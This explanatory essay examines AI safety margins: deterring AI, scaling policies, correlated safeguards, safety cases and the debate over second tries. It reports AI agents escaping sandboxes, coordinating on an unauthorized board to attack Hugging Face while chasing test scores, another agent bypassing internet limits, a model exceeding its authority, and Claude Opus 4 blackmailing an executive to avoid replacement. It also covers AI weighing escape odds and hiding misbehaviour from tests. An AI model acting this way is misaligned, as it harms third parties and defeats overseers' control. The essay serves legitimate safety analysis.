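In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak uses North Korea to explain why he thinks humanity could survive a superintelligence with the wrong aims. He calls Kim Jong Un, whose country has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, one of the most "misaligned" people who ever lived. With those weapons, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other states are far stronger. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. A single superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed, but one among many might fail if the others worked to stop it.

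Barak uses computing power as a rough measure of attack and defence. Suppose hostile systems have 2 percent of the world's computing power. If it takes five units of defence to stop one unit of attack, defenders need 10 percent. If it takes 60 units, they need 120 percent, which is impossible. Barak accepts that the ratio might change but expects it to stay manageable, because very large attacks become disproportionately difficult. But Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in biological weapons and in cyberattacks on infrastructure.

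The argument also assumes that most of the powerful systems will be on our side. But they may have been trained by similar methods, or even be copies of one model, so a flaw that turned one hostile could affect many at once (a common-cause failure). Countries rarely all change sides at once, because their leaders have different interests and think independently.

North Korea is a doubtful example for another reason. Other countries' strength is only part of what restrains Kim. He also wants to keep his life and his power, and he knows he would lose both in a nuclear war. So we can learn little from his example about an opponent that has nothing comparable to lose.

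### Could people deter an AI?

People could deter an AI directly only if it valued something they could threaten, interpreted the threat correctly and could not disarm them.

It is unclear whether anyone can meet the first condition while researchers know so little about the goals of frontier models. An AI with no fear of death might still avoid being shut down because it could not then finish its task. But if a thousand copies were working on the same task, deleting one would barely slow the work. An AI that cared only about finishing its current task might ignore any punishment that came afterwards.

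In experiments published in 2025, Anthropic put models in charge of email at a fictional company, where the messages revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. The threat of replacement clearly affected what the model did, but it led to the harm instead of preventing it. This was not a fair test of deterrence. Schelling stressed that a threat works only if the other side can escape it by complying, and the model could not have avoided replacement by behaving well.

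The experiments also show how difficult the second condition is to meet. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. A model's response to a threat can therefore depend on whether it believes the threat is real, which its developers may not be able to control. If developers routinely test models with invented threats, a model may also come to treat a real threat as another test.

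The third condition is the AI version of a second-strike force. People can threaten to shut a system down only while they control the machines it runs on. Suppose an AI values escaping at 10 and getting caught at -10. It expects to gain from trying whenever its chance of success exceeds one half. Better monitoring lowers that chance, but the chance rises as the AI gets better at hiding, copying itself or persuading its guards. Deterrence would therefore work best on weaker systems, which people could probably control anyway, and worst on the superintelligence that worries Yampolskiy.

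Deterrence could still be useful if an AI that might win decides that the risk is too great and waits. That would give people time to find the problem, but the AI's behaviour would not help them find it, because the AI would follow instructions and pass its tests as an aligned system would.

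## How AI companies use margins, and what the incidents of 2026 showed

AI companies release models that nobody has proved safe. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was probably infeasible. Developers rely on margins instead. They test each model for dangerous abilities, try to stop some way short of the level that worries them, and surround the model with several safeguards in case one fails. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's test agents got past their safeguards and attacked another company.

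### A buffer measured in computing power

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish a policy of this kind. That autumn it described the policy as a set of if-then rules. If a model showed certain dangerous abilities, the company would not release it or train a more powerful one until it had put specified safeguards in place.

A model's abilities can grow a lot during training, and good tests take time, so a model might become dangerous before anyone noticed. Anthropic (2023) therefore promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, with the tests giving a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger began.

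Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units and the tests give a warning at 100. In the worst case, it passes a test at 99 units and the next test comes at 396. The developers then find the problem at 396 units, which leaves a safety factor of 600 / 396, or about 1.5.

This works only if the testers find nearly everything the model can do. Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that nobody could establish a true upper limit on a model's capabilities. If a thief could improve a stolen copy as much as doubling its effective compute would, the model at 396 units would be as dangerous as one at 792, and the buffer would already be used up when testing began.

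Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) explains in its running list of policy changes that its tests in one domain had not been good enough to establish such a buffer, and it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company thought the danger was minimal because models were improving smoothly. Since then it has had to argue, without a fixed number, that a model is far enough from a threshold. By February 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and called the necessary assessments "more subjective than we would like".

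A buffer measured in multiples of computing power also gives developers less time to react as progress speeds up. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of effective compute that normally grows ninefold a year and would grow 81-fold if AI doubled the pace of AI progress. A sixfold buffer would last about ten months at the first rate and five at the second.

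### What the companies' policies require

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it can

- significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons
- replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of that kind
- plausibly sabotage important work, because people rely on it heavily and give it wide access
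- automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams.

Anthropic recommends that every AI developer make a strong argument, at each threshold, that its systems will not lead to a catastrophe. But since it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has not promised to follow this recommendation if other developers do not.

That was a large change from 2023, when the company committed to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind. A footnote said that even if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's to do so. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

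There are now only two situations in which Anthropic commits to delaying a model that could automate AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, in which case Anthropic must do at least as well. It would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, but does not promise one.

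The company argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's worry about competitors is reasonable, but it had the same competitors in mind when it wrote the 2023 footnote. The size of its margin now depends partly on what its competitors do. Bridge codes avoid this problem by binding every builder, so a careful firm does not lose the contract to a careless one. Anthropic would like something similar for AI, with outside bodies deciding which safety arguments are good enough.

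The rewrite also added a requirement to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review any report that covers a model that could automate AI research and that omits too much for a reader to judge the risk. A trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for a review.

OpenAI (2026) still describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company looks for early signs that a model is approaching one. It reviews the argument for safety before releasing a model that has reached a level,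 and before using some of these models at large scale internally.

### Four safeguards and one common cause

Once a model crosses a threshold, companies usually add several safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic planned four safeguards against misuse: limits on who could use a model, filters that checked requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of the answers, and a procedure for finding and blocking new ways around the other three.

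Suppose each of four safeguards misses 1 harmful case in 10. If they fail independently, all four miss the same case

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

of the time, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose there is also a 1 percent chance of a common cause that defeats all four at once. The total becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0101

or about 1 in 100. A fifth safeguard of the same quality would lower this figure by less than 1 percent, while halving the chance of the common cause would cut it roughly in half. Developers who already have four safeguards should therefore spend more effort on making them different from each other than on adding another.

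This is hard when most of the safeguards are themselves AI models. In 2024 Anthropic considered having a small Claude model scan answers and pass suspicious ones to a larger Claude model. A disguised harmful answer that gets past the small model may well get past the larger one, because the company trained both and probably used similar data and methods.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether seven methods of aligning AI could fail for the same reasons. They listed seven conditions under which a method might fail and determined by argument which ones would make each method fail. Three of the methods need relatively few resources. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In the second, an AI rates the answers according to written principles. In the third, a weaker system supervises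 a stronger one.

All three can fail under the same five conditions:

- The model becomes too capable, or improves too suddenly, for its supervisors to keep up.
- It learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer turns out to be no easier than producing it.
- The model behaves well in training but applies what it learned dangerously in new situations.

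The two methods that use AI supervisors have a sixth weakness, because the AI systems may collude.

Bengio's Scientist AI avoids most of these problems, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models, so companies would have little reason to use it. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and change patterns inside a network that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Each method covers most of the other's weaknesses, but both still depend on what the model does in new situations.

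Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They did not measure how often these seven methods fail together, and they left out monitoring and other safeguards that are meant to work even if alignment fails. Physical security, for example, has less in common with training a model than two training methods have with each other, so a company's full set of safeguards may be more varied than the seven methods.

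The number of chances to fail also matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) observes that models that work on a task for a long time have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If safeguards miss 1 in 10,000 harmful actions, and an agent attempts 1,000 such actions during one long task, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or almost 10 percent.

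### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems now use them too. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* proposed in 2024 that AI developers write them for their own decisions and for regulators. Safety cases are appealing because a developer has to explain why its tests and safeguards are sufficient, and other people can look for weak steps in the argument.

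*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument that an AI trained by debate would be honest enough to do research safely. The argument requires four claims to be true: the AI has become good at debating, being good at debating makes it mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in use, and the work can tolerate some errors. The paper presents several of the steps as open problems. Like the argument for MAIM, this one fails if any of its claims is false, whereas layered safeguards allow harm only if every layer fails.

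In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize this kind of work from the point of view of safety engineers. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Engineers start a safety case when design begins and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. AI researchers mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to release, and often base their answer on not having found anything wrong with it. An aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for what a document provides when it only confirms a decision already made.

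Evidence from the whole life of a system is better than a test at the end. But AI developers know much less about which training decisions make a model honest than aircraft engineers know about which design decisions help an engine survive a bird strike. Starting the safety case earlier would give AI developers a better record of what they did and perhaps help them notice a mistake, but they still might not know what they should have done.

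Feakins and colleagues also point out that a safety case needs a standard for acceptable risk. British regulators ask for risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. If the possible harm is human extinction, it is hard to say what cost would be too high, and a company that makes this judgement for itself also pays for the reductions.

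On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed something closer to the engineers' approach. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

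The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the main parts of the proposal. It says developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, track whether it recognizes tests, and store records of its actions where nobody can alter them. They should also attack their own containment to find gaps, and have a monitor that can stop a run automatically. The proposal covers only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model, so by itself it is narrower than a safety case in the engineering sense.

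### The Hugging Face intrusion

The proposal followed the most serious failure of these margins so far. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to isolate the agents from each other and from outside systems. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, conducted a brief independent investigation. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

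METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. Like the system that wrote "let's hack", they were apparently pursuing a good result in a way nobody intended, but this time their method involved another company's computers.

The test's design assumed that the sandboxes would hold and that the agents could not cooperate. Both assumptions failed. The failures were far from independent, because the agents could share what they learned. About 500 agents took no part, but that did little to protect Hugging Face from the 700 that did.

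Detection was also slow. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A safety case that relied on OpenAI's monitoring to stop an escape would have been wrong about that too.

The safeguards that worked were mostly Hugging Face's. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI could still contain its agents once it knew they were responsible. OpenAI then slowed its work at considerable cost. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking.

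OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of the work in which models use tools. It now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff should stop the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power the monitored models use. The computing power this margin requires can be measured, like the extra steel in a bridge, but nobody can yet calculate how much safety the margin adds.

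The new arrangements did not prevent another escape. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) had concluded that nobody should currently train frontier models with live internet access, and that developers should not rely on sandboxes alone to contain them.

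### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. In November OpenAI named Astra as an example of how it holds back models that need more time to meet its safety standards.

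This time the margin worked as intended. Testers found a problem before release, and OpenAI gave up a launch that would probably have earned a lot of money. The decision is good evidence that the company will act on a clear warning, at least soon after a public embarrassment and while other developers are also talking about slowing down.

It is weaker evidence about the tests, because they caught this model but we don't know how many problems they missed in others. A model that exceeds its authority during a test is also easier to catch than one that recognizes the test and waits until it is over to misbehave. Any model that passes could therefore have problems the tests missed.

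### Achiam and Byrnes on ordinary engineering

Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, has argued since at least 2021 that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields. He called the rejection of those practices one of the dumbest mistakes a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he asked for hundreds of pages specifying how a system should behave in each application and how much error people could accept.

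Steven Byrnes, who worked as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021 before moving to AI safety, replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. He agrees that the practices are necessary but thinks nobody knows how to apply them to AGI. His former colleagues built parts for missiles and for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each part had to do and the conditions it would meet, and they had a model of how it worked that predicted the result of every test. If a measurement differed from the prediction, they concluded that they had misunderstood something, even if the part worked.

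An AI that could found and run a company would not meet the first of these conditions. Byrnes asks what specification anyone could have given Jeff Bezos in 1994 for running a cloud computing business, a kind of business that did not yet exist. Such an AI would be valuable because it could work out what to do when nobody else knew.

Byrnes thinks it does not help much to specify only what the AI must not do, such as breaking the law. An AI that follows only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is. If it follows the spirit, a single line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. In either case, developers lack a model of the AI that would let them predict whether it will obey.

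This probably underrates long specifications for the systems that exist now. A commenter on the essay points out that developers already write them, on topics from weapons to medical advice, and that these specifications are a large part of safety work on chatbots. Even an AI that wants to follow the spirit of its instructions needs to know what people want when their wishes conflict. But Byrnes is right that a longer specification would not show that the AI wants to follow it.

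Another commenter suggests making AI highly reliable at narrow tasks first, as car makers do with parts. Byrnes compares this to testing a car only on a warm, dry, indoor track. It might work 99.99 percent of the time there and 10 percent of the time at high speed in cold rain. If only 1 trip in 100 takes place in such rain, the overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.009

or about 90 times the rate on the track. Driving more laps would measure the track figure more precisely without revealing the problem. This is distribution shift, and it limits what any number of tests can show when the tests leave out important conditions.

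A car maker can test how a car handles rain by driving it in the rain, but AI developers cannot safely recreate the conditions that worry Byrnes most, in which very capable systems spread through the economy, invent new technologies and could take control permanently if they chose to. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem in 2026, when some of its staff began using a model built for long tasks and it failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI concluded that tests should match the kinds and lengths of tasks a model is given in real use. It was able to build new tests from the failures because they were small enough to study afterwards.

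### Is there a second try?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think AI developers will eventually face a failure that nobody can study. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can test and correct their methods only before an AI is able to defeat humanity, but those methods have to work afterward. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

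Space probes also show that a first attempt can succeed. Byrnes recalls that the instrument his colleagues built for the solar probe worked, although nobody could test it in the sun's atmosphere beforehand. They succeeded because they understood the instrument and its surroundings well enough to predict what would happen. He wants the same kind of understanding for AI but says he does not know how to get it.

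Many developers reply that there will be no single launch. They can release a model to a few staff, then to more staff, then to the public, and correct it at each stage. Suppose a flaw causes 1 serious error in 1,000 tasks. If a company releases the model to everyone at once and it does 10 million tasks before anyone can react, it will make about 10,000 serious errors. A trial of 10,000 tasks would reveal the flaw after about ten errors. OpenAI cited its experience with the long-running model as support for this approach. The company paused access, improved the model's training and monitoring, then restored access to a limited group.

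Byrnes thinks gradual progress does not answer the objection. He writes that if a large bomb might ignite the atmosphere, it does not help to test one a tenth as powerful and then keep doubling the power, because the harmless explosions would not show where the limit was. In the real case, a calculation showed that the bomb was safe.

The comparison with igniting the atmosphere is fair only if dangerous behaviour appears suddenly. Testing smaller bombs could not have given warning of ignition, but less capable AI systems have already escaped from sandboxes, broken into a company's computers and coordinated without permission, while people could still stop them. These incidents are evidence for the gradual approach. They are weaker evidence that it would work on an AI that behaves well until it expects misbehaviour to succeed, because such a system could pass through every stage without showing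 the flaw.

The other reply is that people will have many AI systems instead of one. A third commenter on Byrnes's essay compares the task to building a reliable institution from unreliable people. If 1 system in 1,000 is misaligned and a dangerous action needs approval from three systems, the chance that all three are misaligned is one in a billion, provided their faults are independent. This safeguard fails if the systems share a flaw, as does Barak's hope that other systems would stop a hostile one. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents failed together. Companies could reduce this danger by requiring approval from systems that come from different developers, were trained in different ways and cannot communicate with each other.

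Yudkowsky and Soares could accept both replies and still point out that one of the steps will be the first at which an AI could win. Developers would then depend on what they had learned from weaker systems. How useful those lessons are depends on how similar the next system is to the last, and on whether developers have had time to understand each failure before taking the next step. In 2026 OpenAI had about ten weeks between the attack on Hugging Face and the next escape, and it released a more capable model in that time.
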